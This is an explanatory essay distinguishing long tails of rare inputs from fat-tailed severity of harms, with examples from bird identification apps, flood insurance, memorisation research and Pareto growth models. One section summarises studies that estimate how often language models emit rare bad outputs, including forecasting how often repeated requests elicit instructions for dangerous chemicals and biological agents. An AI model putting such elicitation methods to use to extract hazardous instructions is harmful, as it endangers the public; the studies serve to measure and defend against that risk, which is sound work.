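# Rare inputs and extreme harms: two meanings of "tail" in machine learning safety

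## Two different distributions that are both said to have a tail

The tail of a distribution is, roughly, the part far from its centre or peak. Machine learning researchers and risk analysts apply the word to different distributions. A machine learning system has a long tail of inputs when it encounters many kinds of input, most of them rarely. In risk analysis, losses have a fat tail when a single loss can be enormous compared with a typical one. Arguments about the safety of machine learning draw on both ideas.

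Merlin is a free phone app from Cornell University's ornithology lab that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. It can identify more than 8,000 species from photos, according to *MerlinVision*, a page of Cornell's wildlife media archive, the Macaulay Library. It can identify roughly 2,300 by sound, and a species is added to that list only after birders have uploaded 150 recordings of it and Cornell's experts have annotated every one, according to The Spokesman-Review's *App-driven birding attracts flocks of enthusiasts to Colombia* (May 2026). Many species are scarce in the data, and the app sometimes misidentifies them, but an ordinary mistake leads only to a false entry in a list or perhaps a wasted walk. eBird, the sister site where birders log their sightings, advises them in *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* to treat Merlin's suggestions as "input from an experienced birder,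 not definitive answers" and to enter a less specific identification when they are unsure.

The US National Flood Insurance Program insures buildings against one familiar hazard, flooding, but its losses are occasionally very large. Hurricanes Katrina, Ike and Sandy left it with a massive debt. Resources' *Flood Insurance Claims* added up the program's claims from 1978 to 2012 by month and by census tract (a small statistical district) and found the distribution "decidedly fat-tailed". It warns that past averages predict future losses badly.

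On a graph of the app's data, the horizontal axis lists species, and the height of the curve shows how often each one turns up. Species have no natural order, so whoever draws the graph has to impose one, here from most to least common, left to right. The curve starts high and then stays low for a long way. On the insurer's graph, the horizontal axis shows dollars, which have a natural order and meaningful distances, since a loss of $100 million is ten times a loss of $10 million. This curve also falls to the right, and the two can look much alike, but the far right of the app's graph is a bird that hardly anyone photographs, while the far right of the insurer's is a ruinous flood.

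Both graphs show a probability distribution, which gives a probability to every possible outcome (or, for a quantity like money, to every range of values), with the probabilities adding up to one. The outcomes on the app's graph are categories of input, such as a bird species, a type of request or a type of road situation. Frequency is how often something happens per stated unit, such as per thousand photographs or per year. Severity is the size of the loss from one harmful event, in deaths, money or another stated unit, so it depends on what counts as one event. The loss from a single house can't exceed the house's value, but the census-tract totals are so extreme because one flood damages many houses.

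Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity. In their work on the heavy tails of river floods, Merz et al. (2022) likewise define flood risk as damage times its probability. An insurer that expects 50 claims a year, averaging $40,000 each, has an expected loss of $2 million a year. So does one that pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $200 million in the remaining one. The first insurer can set its premiums from a few years of records. The second has about a 74 per cent chance of going thirty years without a claim, in which case an estimate of its expected loss from those records would be zero. Expected loss doesn't show this difference, so severity needs its own distribution.

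### The vocabulary of tails

The phrase "long tail" became widely known through business. In October 2004 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, applied it to the demand curve of online shops. When titles are ranked by sales, a few bestsellers are at the left and a vast number of obscure books trail off to the right. Together, the obscure books can rival the bestsellers in sales. *Fat-tailed and long-tailed distributions*, a post by Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, repeats Anderson's image of internet searches as a lizard with a one-inch head and a 221-mile tail.

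Machine learning uses the same picture, but there the tail is a difficulty rather than a market. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, examined bird photographs from eBird, the street trees of Pasadena, and plants and animals recorded on the website iNaturalist. In each dataset, a few species had many examples and most had few. Researchers call the common categories head classes and the others tail classes, as *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026) does for aerial and satellite images. They also commonly report results separately for classes with many, medium and few examples, which *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) defends as a way to check whether a method helps the neglected classes at all.

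These researchers usually measure how common a category is by counting its training images, whereas a user cares how often it comes up in practice. The two tend to be correlated, because the birds that people photograph often are also the ones they ask about often. But a test set can be designed to remove this correlation. Van Horn and Perona tested on 30 images of every species, common or rare, so their overall accuracy is an average over species, not the accuracy a birder would get on an ordinary walk.

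"Heavy-tailed" is a statement about sizes. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define it by comparison with the exponential distribution, under which every further step of a fixed length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. Write P(X > x) for the probability that a loss X exceeds the level x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number μ, however small, the ratio

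P(X > x) / e^(−μx)

has no upper limit as x grows. In words, the chance of exceeding x falls off more slowly than any exponential. The gap opens quickly. Compare an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, for which P(X > x) = 1/x² from x = 1 upwards. The chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential and 1 in 100 under the Pareto. Above 20, it is about 1 in 485 million and 1 in 400.

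*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) uses "fat-tailed" more narrowly than "heavy-tailed". A distribution is fat-tailed if, for large x, P(X > x) behaves like a power law x^(−α), up to a slowly varying factor. The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the more the largest events dominate. (Corral calls 1/α the "tail index" instead, so readers comparing papers need to check which definition each one uses.) The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed.

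That last distinction can determine whether the expected harm is finite. Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb had claimed that the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19, follow a power law at the upper end. Corral fitted both a power law and a log-normal to the same data and concluded that either could explain them. But the fitted power law, with α of about 0.34, implies an infinite expected death toll, while the log-normal implies a finite one.

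Every real loss has a maximum; an epidemic, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that any quantity with a maximum is, strictly speaking, light-tailed. The harm from Merlin is light-tailed in practice too, because misnaming a bird can do little damage. For epidemics, the maximum is so far above any recorded toll that it barely affects the fit. When Corral allowed for a world population of 7.7 billion, the largest toll, about 138 million, changed by less than one per cent. Calling real losses fat-tailed therefore describes them only over the range that matters in practice.

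Probability theorists use "long-tailed" in a strict sense that differs from Anderson's. If a long-tailed quantity exceeds a high level, it almost certainly exceeds it by any fixed further amount. Formally, for every fixed c, the probability that X exceeds x + c, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. With the Pareto distribution above and c = 1, that probability is 83 per cent at x = 10 and 99.8 per cent at x = 1,000. Under the exponential, it stays at 37 per cent as x grows. Every fat-tailed distribution is long-tailed in this sense, and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed, but neither converse holds, and *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) constructs a heavy-tailed function that is not long-tailed. The strict sense applies to the insurer's dollars but not to species, because it requires adding a fixed amount to a value.

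The tail of book sales data can be either the bestsellers or all the other titles, depending on how the data are plotted. Nair and colleagues list the number of copies that books sell among heavy-tailed quantities. Their axis counts copies, so the tail is the bestsellers. Anderson's axis ranks titles, which makes the tail everything else. In a post for SAS, Wicklin puts both kinds under the heading "heavy-tailed", with a category 5 hurricane striking Miami as the example of a fat tail and little-used search terms as the example of a long one.

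Specialists do not agree on the terms either. Nair and colleagues remark that if you ask five people from different communities what "heavy-tailed" means, you will probably get five answers. The Mathematical Association of America's review of the textbook *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* describes common usage as fuzzy for everything between the plainest cases. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) reserves "fat tails" for power laws and for tails so thick that he thinks nobody can tell them from power laws. He avoids "heavy" and "long" because he finds them ambiguous. Other authors also call the log-normal fat-tailed.

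From here on, a "long tail" of inputs means the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system encounters, and I don't use "long-tailed" in its strict probability-theory sense. "Heavy-tailed" and "fat-tailed" describe the severity of harms. A heavy-tailed distribution falls off more slowly than any exponential, and a fat-tailed one falls off like a power law.

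### Rare inputs, rare failures and rare large losses

People use "rare event" to mean an unusual input, a wrong output or a very large loss, and any of these can occur without the others.

Rare inputs often cause failures, but not always. Van Horn and Perona found that cutting the number of training images to a tenth at least doubled the error rate. However, *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites two studies, by Sinha and colleagues (2022) and Ma and colleagues (2023), in which accuracy did not exactly track the number of examples and some tail classes did better than head classes. A rare bird with an unusual bill is presumably easier to identify than one of several common brown birds.

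A rare failure can also occur on familiar input. Van Horn and Perona trained a network on ten species, with 10,000 images of each, and it still misidentified 12 of the 300 test pictures. For example, it mistook an osprey for a great blue heron, although both were among the ten species.

A rare large loss may also occur without an unusual input or a mistake. When a hurricane floods a city, the insurer receives claims of the usual kind and pays what it promised, but far too many claims arrive in the same week. Merz et al. connect heavy tails with a different kind of human error, in which people underestimate the probability of extreme floods and end up with inadequate insurance cover.

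Where losses do come through a system's mistakes, the pieces fit together as a product. For any one category, the chance that the next input belongs to it, gets a wrong output and causes a large loss is

P(category) × P(wrong output, given the category) × P(large loss, given the wrong output and the category).

Adding this up over all categories gives the chance of a large loss from the next input. A long tail of inputs concerns only the first factor. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a certain owl and the app misnames it half the time, that failure happens once in 200,000 photographs. The third factor is practically zero for a wrong bird name, so no large loss follows, even though nearly 40 million people have installed the app.

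Everyday systems fill all four combinations of the two properties:

| | Severity not fat-tailed | Fat-tailed severity |
|---|---|---|
| **No long tail of inputs** | A coin-operated ticket machine: a handful of coin types, and a mistake costs at most the price of a ticket | A flood insurer: one familiar hazard, and a few floods that can outweigh years of ordinary claims |
| **Long tail of inputs** | A bird identification app: thousands of species, many seldom seen, and a mistake costs a false entry in a list | A health insurer: thousands of diagnoses, most of them uncommon, and a few enormous hospital bills |

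Hospital discharge bills are in the table because Roger Cooke and Daan Nieboer count them among fat-tailed quantities, along with flood damage and crop losses. Resources for the Future's *Fat-Tailed Distributions* summarises their work. The health insurer is also the example most likely to mislead, because it has both thousands of rare diagnoses and a few ruinous bills. The rare diagnoses may cause those bills, but the bills could equally come from common illnesses with long complications, and only records that match each bill to its diagnosis could settle the question. Similarly, an argument in machine learning that moves from the endless variety of rare inputs to extreme harm needs evidence linking the harm to those inputs. What further facts must hold before rare inputs produce extreme losses, and do the people who make this argument say what those facts are?

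## What the long tail of inputs does to a learning system

How much of a system's work comes from rare categories depends on how steeply frequency falls from the most common category to the least. The usual model is Zipf's law, after George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard linguist who studied how often each word occurs in English text. Rank the categories from most to least common, and write r for the rank. Under Zipf's law, the category at rank r has the frequency

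f(r) = C × r^(−a),

where a is a positive number that sets how steep the decline is, and C is whatever number makes the frequencies add up to one. For English words a is close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one.

With a = 1 and one million categories, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.39, and the share of inputs in the category ranked r is 1/r divided by that total. The first 1,000 terms add up to 7.49, so a developer who tested only the 1,000 most common categories would cover 52 per cent of inputs. The first 100,000 terms add up to 12.09, which leaves 2.30, or 16 per cent of inputs, for the last 900,000 categories, even though none of these comes up more than about once in 1.4 million inputs.

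The shares depend heavily on a:

| a | Share of the top 1,000 categories | Share of the last 900,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 68% |
| 1 | 52% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 0.2% |

With a = 1.5, there are as many rare categories as before, but they hardly ever come up, so the inputs don't have a long tail. A long tail doesn't require Zipf's law either. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman plots the sightings of 591 species in a 2003 survey of North American birds. The counts span more than five orders of magnitude, but he thinks they probably follow a log-normal distribution instead.

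### One set of counts, two tails

As with book sales, which categories form the tail depends on how the counts are plotted. Adamic's *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto* illustrates this with the websites that customers of the internet provider AOL visited on one day in December 1997. Yahoo.com had 129,641 visitors, the second most popular site had 25,528, and 70,000 sites had one visitor each. A rank plot orders the sites from most to least popular, so those 70,000 sites form the tail at the right. On a size plot, the horizontal axis shows the number of visitors, and the height of the curve shows how many sites had that number. The 70,000 sites then form the peak at the left, and Yahoo and a few other very popular sites form the tail at the right.

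One step of algebra leads from the first plot to the second. If the site at rank r has s visitors, then r sites have s visitors or more. Under Zipf's law, s = K × r^(−a), where K is the number of visitors to the top site. Solving for r gives

r = (K / s)^(1/a).

The number of sites with at least s visitors is therefore proportional to s^(−1/a), a power law with tail index 1/a. Adamic and Newman also give exponents for the density, which concerns sites with about s visitors rather than at least s. The density exponent is always one higher, 1 + 1/a. In AOL's rank plot, a is close to 1, so the density exponent should be about 2, and Adamic's fit gave 2.07. The result is sensitive to the fitting method, however. When she drew a straight line through the raw counts on logarithmic axes, the few scattered points for the largest sites lowered the exponent to 1.17. Newman got 2.40 for 60,000 AOL users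 on 1 December 1997, and allowed that two power laws with slightly different exponents might describe the data better than one.

Because the two exponents are reciprocals, a fatter tail on the size plot means a lighter one on the rank plot. With a = 1.5, the tail index of the sizes is 2/3, and a few very large categories hold nearly everything. The last 900,000 categories account for 0.2 per cent of the total, compared with 68 per cent when a = 0.5 and the tail index is 2. Newman gives the example of American surnames in 1990, when about 75 per cent of people had one of the 15,000 most common names, which were 1 per cent of an estimated 1.5 million. He puts the dividing line between meeting people with uncommon names often and meeting them seldom at a density exponent of 2, which corresponds to a = 1.

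"Heavy tails" and "long tails" are easy to mix up because both are associated with the Pareto and Zipf distributions, as in *A Tale of the Tails*, a tutorial on internet measurements by Mahanti, Carlsson and colleagues. But even where category sizes have a fat tail, "size" means a count of visits or photographs. For a bird app, the extreme value is the mallard, because users upload an enormous number of pictures of it.

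### Categories that the training data lack

A system trained on a finite sample will have seen some rare categories a few times, some once and many never. The missing mass is the probability that the next input belongs to a category that the sample lacks. It may seem impossible to estimate, since it concerns exactly what nobody has observed, but there is a simple method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Count the categories that appear exactly once and divide by the sample size:

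missing mass ≈ (number of categories seen once) / (number of inputs in the sample).

The chance that the next input belongs to a new category is about the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the sample size. This works because an input removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its category is missing from the remaining inputs only if it was the sole example, and the chance of that is the number of categories seen once divided by the sample size. If a birder has 500 photographs and 20 species each appear in only one of them, the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is about 4 per cent.

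Suppose a developer collects one million inputs from the million-category Zipf distribution above. About 150,000 categories will appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 15 per cent for the missing mass. The true value, calculated from the known frequencies, is also 15 per cent. About 780,000 categories will not appear at all. With a tenth of the data, the missing mass would be 31 per cent, and with ten times the data it would still be 2.6 per cent. Philip Koopman's calculation of how many miles a self-driving car must drive before it has encountered most of its surprises deals with the same slow decline.

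Language modellers ran into this problem early, because most possible pairs of words never occur in any given text. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* cites work that used an enhanced version of the Good–Turing method to estimate the probabilities of English word pairs.

The estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the sample. A bird app trained in Ohio would encounter far more unfamiliar species in Colombia than an estimate based on its Ohio singletons would predict. The missing mass also measures only unfamiliarity. A network may well name an unfamiliar category correctly because it resembles familiar ones, and if it doesn't, the missing mass doesn't measure the resulting harm. If the worst a misnaming can do is waste someone's walk, that limit holds however many species are unseen.

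### Learning from a single example

The categories that appear once are also central to one explanation of why neural networks memorise. Standard training fits nearly every training example, even mislabelled ones and photographs in which the object is barely recognisable. Networks trained this way are among the most accurate on new data, although textbooks treat such close fitting as overfitting, which should make them less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the long tail makes memorisation necessary for high accuracy.

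He first defines memorisation. Train a network many times with a certain labelled example in the data, and many times without it. The memorisation score is the difference between the two chances that the network gives the example its recorded label:

mem = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it).

If a network always labels a photograph correctly after training on it, but only one time in ten without training on it, the photograph's score is 0.9. A typical photograph scores near zero because the network can predict its label from similar photographs.

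Suppose that a training set of n photographs contains just one of a certain kind. If that kind has a frequency of around 1 in n, more will appear and the label is worth memorising. If the photograph is an outlier whose kind will never recur, memorising it gains nothing. The learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so it has to memorise the outliers to capture the useful cases, and under a long-tailed distribution there are enough useful cases to matter. Memorising a label that may be wrong is also worthwhile, as long as it is still the most likely one. When a category has plenty of other examples, memorising a wrong label does harm, because the learner could infer the right one from the others.

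Feldman considers 50,000 categories that follow Zipf's law with a = 1 and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. He assumes that a learner can't infer one category's label from the others. About 17 per cent of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their category, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 17 per cent of future inputs will come from unseen categories. With ten equally common labels, even the best learner gets nine in ten of those inputs wrong, which accounts for the minimum error rate of about 15 per cent that Feldman gives. A learner that doesn't memorise the single examples does worse. A category that has appeared once has an expected frequency of 0.47/n, so each such category the learner gets wrong adds that much to its expected error rate. If it guesses on all 8,500 and gets nine in ten wrong, the extra error is about 7 percentage points.

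The theory also fits results from training methods that limit memorisation to protect privacy. Feldman cites experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which private training cut accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. In other work he cites, accuracy fell more for groups that were less well represented in the data.

A direct test would remove one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 and retrain often enough to get reliable scores, which would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used far fewer. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data, so that each example was in the training data of some networks but not others, and then compared the two groups. This took 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,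 and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes).

On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. That difference is fairly small, and it doesn't establish that any particular memorised picture helped with a particular test picture. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class, where the network had memorised the training picture and leaving it out clearly lowered accuracy on the test picture. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92 per cent of the test set. Of these test pictures, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training picture. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike in some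 obvious way. As the theory predicts, memorisation played a much smaller role on the digits, which vary little and have many examples per class.

Later work has extended the theory more than overturned it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites language studies as part of the evidence for it. The survey also warns that memorising wrong patterns may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, stresses that a network can memorise an unusual example without doing better on any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further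 than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

In all of this research, every error counts equally, regardless of its consequences. A network that memorises the only photograph of a rare mushroom gains the same 0.47/n whether the mushroom is edible or poisonous.

### Scoring accuracy on rare categories

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system gets right. If the test set reflects everyday use, common classes dominate this figure, and a system can score well while failing on nearly every rare class. Researchers on long-tailed recognition therefore prefer class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. When they report results separately for many-, medium- and few-shot classes, many-shot usually means more than 100 training images, medium-shot 20 to 100, and few-shot fewer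 than 20.

An app that recognises three kinds of mushroom might receive 1,000 photographs from users, 900 of the first kind, 90 of the second and 10 of the third. If it correctly identifies 95 per cent of the first kind, 80 per cent of the second and 30 per cent of the third, its ordinary accuracy is 93 per cent and its class-balanced accuracy is 68 per cent. Retraining might then double accuracy on the rare mushroom to 60 per cent while lowering accuracy on the common one to 93 per cent. Class-balanced accuracy would rise to 78 per cent, but ordinary accuracy would fall to 91.5 per cent, and users would get 85 wrong answers per thousand photographs instead of 70.

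Methods for long-tailed recognition often make this trade deliberately. During training, balanced softmax, for example, adds a bonus to each class's score equal to the logarithm of the number of training images in that class. The network learns to rely on the bonus to predict common classes, so it predicts them less often when the bonus is removed at test time.

Whether the retrained mushroom app is safer depends on which mushroom is poisonous and which mistakes the app makes, and accuracy figures don't include this information. If the common mushroom is poisonous and the app sometimes labels it edible, retraining has made the app more dangerous, because wrong answers about that mushroom have risen from 45 to 63 per thousand photographs. If the rare mushroom is the poisonous one, the app has probably become safer. Class-balanced accuracy falls more for a mistake on a rare class than for one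 on a common class, but a rare mushroom isn't necessarily dangerous. To measure danger, a developer would have to assign a penalty to each kind of confusion, with a much larger penalty for labeling a poisonous mushroom edible than for the reverse.

### Estimating the probability of rare bad outputs

Nobody can list every category of input to a language model and test each one, because the model answers questions about nearly anything. Some researchers instead specify a source of inputs and a bad output, and estimate how often inputs from that source produce that output. Ordinary testing can't estimate this rate if the output is rare enough. A developer who runs 65,536 test inputs will almost certainly see no cases of a behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs, or once in a trillion, and so can't tell the two rates apart.

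Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave their methods this budget of 65,536 runs. They used small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The "bad" output was a single token (a word or piece of a word) that the model would rank as the most likely next one for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. To find the correct probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples of each kind of input.

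One group of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution altered to produce the rare output more often, then weights the results to correct for this. If the altered distribution makes an input a thousand times likelier, a rare output from that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other group, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would combine to produce the rare output, even if it never appears in the sample. The better of its two versions splits each set of internal numbers into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are reliable only if the two parts are independent.

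Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method barely improved on always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, since importance sampling fails whenever it can't find an input that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a given hash, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that hash would occur.

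To score the estimates, they used a loss function that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is zero for an exact estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. This asymmetry probably suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. But the penalty is the same for harmful and harmless tokens, and Wu and Hilton chose the tokens at random within the probability range. They suggest that a later version could test for "writes buggy code" by having GPT-4 read the output and answer yes or no. A misspelt menu label and a hole in a bank's security would both count as a yes. In a footnote about searching for catastrophic behaviour, they say that "catastrophe" would need a very demanding definition, one that a model could not meet by accident.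 That definition alone would then determine what counts as severe enough, and the estimated probability would depend on it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used full-size commercial models to study how risk grows from a small test to a large deployment. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call a request's chance of producing a given bad output its elicitation probability. Even if this probability is only 1 in 100,000 for each request, the chance of at least one bad output across 100,000 requests is 63 per cent.

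Their forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous requests. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n requests. They found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n. For example, if the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the worst in 10,000 should be at about 10^−4.5 and the worst in 100,000 at about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest scores in the test and extrapolate from it.

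This power law describes how a probability approaches one as the number of requests grows, and it differs from a power law of losses. The "tail" in "Gumbel-tail method" refers to the requests most likely to succeed.

They tested it on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test scores had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, and it underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for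 theirs. A later experiment that sampled whole answers from one model had a much smaller average error of 0.17. All these tests assume that the deployed model receives the same mixture of requests as in the test, but real attackers adapt.

Jones and colleagues justify the work by severity, since for some risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". But they count only whether a bad output occurs. In most of the experiments, that output was one particular sentence or a telling keyword in it, which for chlorine gas was "bleach". Recipes for chlorine gas and for a biological agent each count as one bad output, although the possible death tolls differ enormously. They also apply thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but these concern how reliably a request works, not how much damage the answer could do. They judged severity earlier, when they listed the 19 substances and chose words to stand for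 useful help.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) grades the "severity" of a response by its length in tokens or by how much it repeats itself, and estimates the probability of exceeding a threshold such as 20,000 tokens. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the longest responses. It then varies those prompts, accepting only variants whose responses still meet the length cut-off, and again keeps the top tenth. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three rounds of selection gave cut-offs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 by a third gives a probability of roughly 1 in 3,000. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the probability was about 1 in 76, and in nearly every such case hidden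 reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the user got no text.

Eshra and colleagues could check the method against plain random sampling in four configurations, and the average estimates agreed with it. But the probabilities depend strongly on the prompts, which are strings of tokens from a second language model's vocabulary. Few users would type anything like them. When the researchers changed that second model, the estimate for one Nvidia model fell from 55 per cent to 0.9 per cent. They so present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates that users would experience.

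Response length is at least close to a real loss, because the operator pays for computing time and a response twice as long costs about twice as much. Yet most of their experiments stop an open-weight model three tokens past the threshold, so they record 20,003 tokens both for a response that would have ended at 21,000 and for one that would have run to two million. Further tests with higher thresholds and limits of up to 100,000 tokens show a little more of the curve. But the probability of crossing any single threshold doesn't show whether losses stop just beyond it or grow a thousand times larger.

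## What makes the severity of losses fat-tailed

The simplest fat-tailed model of severity is the Pareto law. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. With α = 1.16, 45 per cent of the losses that reach $1 million go on to exceed $2 million, and 45 per cent of those that reach $1 billion go on to exceed $2 billion. Newman proves that only a power law looks the same at every scale in this way. A loss that has already grown huge therefore gives no sign of being near its end. Under an exponential law with a mean of $1 million, a loss that had somehow reached $1 billion would end, on average, only $1 million higher.

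The mean of the Pareto law is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. Any actual set of records has a finite average, but when α is 1 or less, that average never settles, because occasionally a new loss is comparable to all the earlier ones combined. When α is between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly, and the usual margins of error don't apply because they require a finite variance. Newman's fits imply a tail index of about 0.8 both for solar flares and for the death rates of wars between 1816 and 1980, so the average death rate of past wars is a poor guide to that of the next one.

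The tail index α also determines how much of the total loss comes from the largest events. Under the Pareto law, the largest 1 per cent of losses make up 0.01^((α − 1)/α) of the total, which is about 53 per cent when α = 1.16. The same index gives the "80/20 rule", in which the top fifth makes up four fifths of the total. Under an exponential law, the largest 1 per cent make up about 6 per cent.

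A fat tail doesn't guarantee that much concentration, however. With α = 3, the largest 1 per cent of losses account for only 4.6 per cent of the total, slightly less than under the exponential law. But the largest millionth account for about seven times as large a share as under the exponential law.

### Growth and containment

A power law can arise from two ordinary assumptions. The first is that a harm starts at size m and grows in proportion to its current size, as a computer worm does when every infected machine infects others. If it grows at rate g, the loss after time t is m × e^(gt). The second is that responders are as likely to stop the harm in one hour as in any other, however large it has become. If the containment rate is c, the chance that the harm is still spreading after time t is e^(−ct).

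For the loss to exceed x, the harm must keep spreading until it reaches that size, which takes

t = ln(x/m) / g.

The chance that it lasts that long is

P(X > x) = e^(−c × ln(x/m)/g) = (m/x)^(c/g).

This is the Pareto law with α = c/g. Long periods without containment are exponentially rare, but the loss grows exponentially during them, and the two exponentials combine into a power law. Newman credits this version of the argument to Reed and Hughes, who proposed it to explain the sizes of cities, incomes and groups of species. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) explains that the argument is appealing because it derives a surprising pattern from exponential relationships, which arise naturally in many processes.

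Suppose a worm initially does $1,000 of damage, and the total doubles every day, while responders stop half of the surviving outbreaks each day. After ten days, one outbreak in 1,024 is still spreading and has done just over $1 million of damage. After twenty days, about one in a million is still spreading, with just over $1 billion of damage. Both g and c are 0.69 per day, so α = 1. Outbreaks that end on any given day add $693 to the expected loss, because the damage doubles each day while the share of outbreaks still spreading halves. If there is no limit on how long an outbreak can last, the expected loss is infinite.

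If responders stop three quarters of the surviving outbreaks each day instead of half, α rises to 2. The expected loss is then $2,000, and only one outbreak in a million costs more than $1 million. α would also rise to 2 if responders still stopped half the outbreaks each day but the worm were slowed to double every two days.

Two outbreaks that spread and stop at the same rates, g and c, have the same tail of losses, even if one began when an employee opened a routine phishing email and the other when a program received an input that nobody had seen before. The rarity of the trigger affects how many outbreaks there are, but it affects their severity only if it also changes the speed of the spread or of the response.

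The derivation is sensitive to its assumptions. If losses grow by a fixed amount each day, as when someone forgets to switch off a rented server, random containment makes their distribution exponential. The tail also becomes exponential if larger outbreaks prompt a larger response, so that c rises in proportion to the damage.

The random timing matters too. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) points out that random proportional growth gives a log-normal distribution, which isn't fat-tailed, if the growth always stops after the same fixed time. The paper finds that such growth, combined with differences in when each county's outbreak began, can explain the power law at the upper end of case counts across US counties. The random time in that model is the age of the outbreak at the time of the count, and containment plays no part. Newman describes several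 other mechanisms that produce power laws, so a power law in a set of losses isn't evidence on its own that growth and containment produced it.

### Why a wildfire can grow and a shark attack can't

Hendrycks (2024), in *Safety Engineering*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, discusses extreme events as part of risk management. A review question in its section *Tail Events and Black Swans* asks students to compare shark attacks with wildfires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attacks make up a small share of all the deaths and injuries, and it's possible to predict the rough size of the next one. In a forest, fire spreads easily from one tree to its neighbours. A few fires may therefore do most of the damage, and the best guess about the next fire could be wrong by orders of magnitude. (The textbook calls wildfires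 "long-tailed", which means fat-tailed in the terms used here.)

In the growth model, losses have a fatter tail when damage produces more damage. This happens in wildfires, where burning trees ignite other trees, but not in shark attacks, where one swimmer's injury doesn't cause others. Shark attacks are also much rarer than wildfires, so the rarer event in this pair has the thinner tail.

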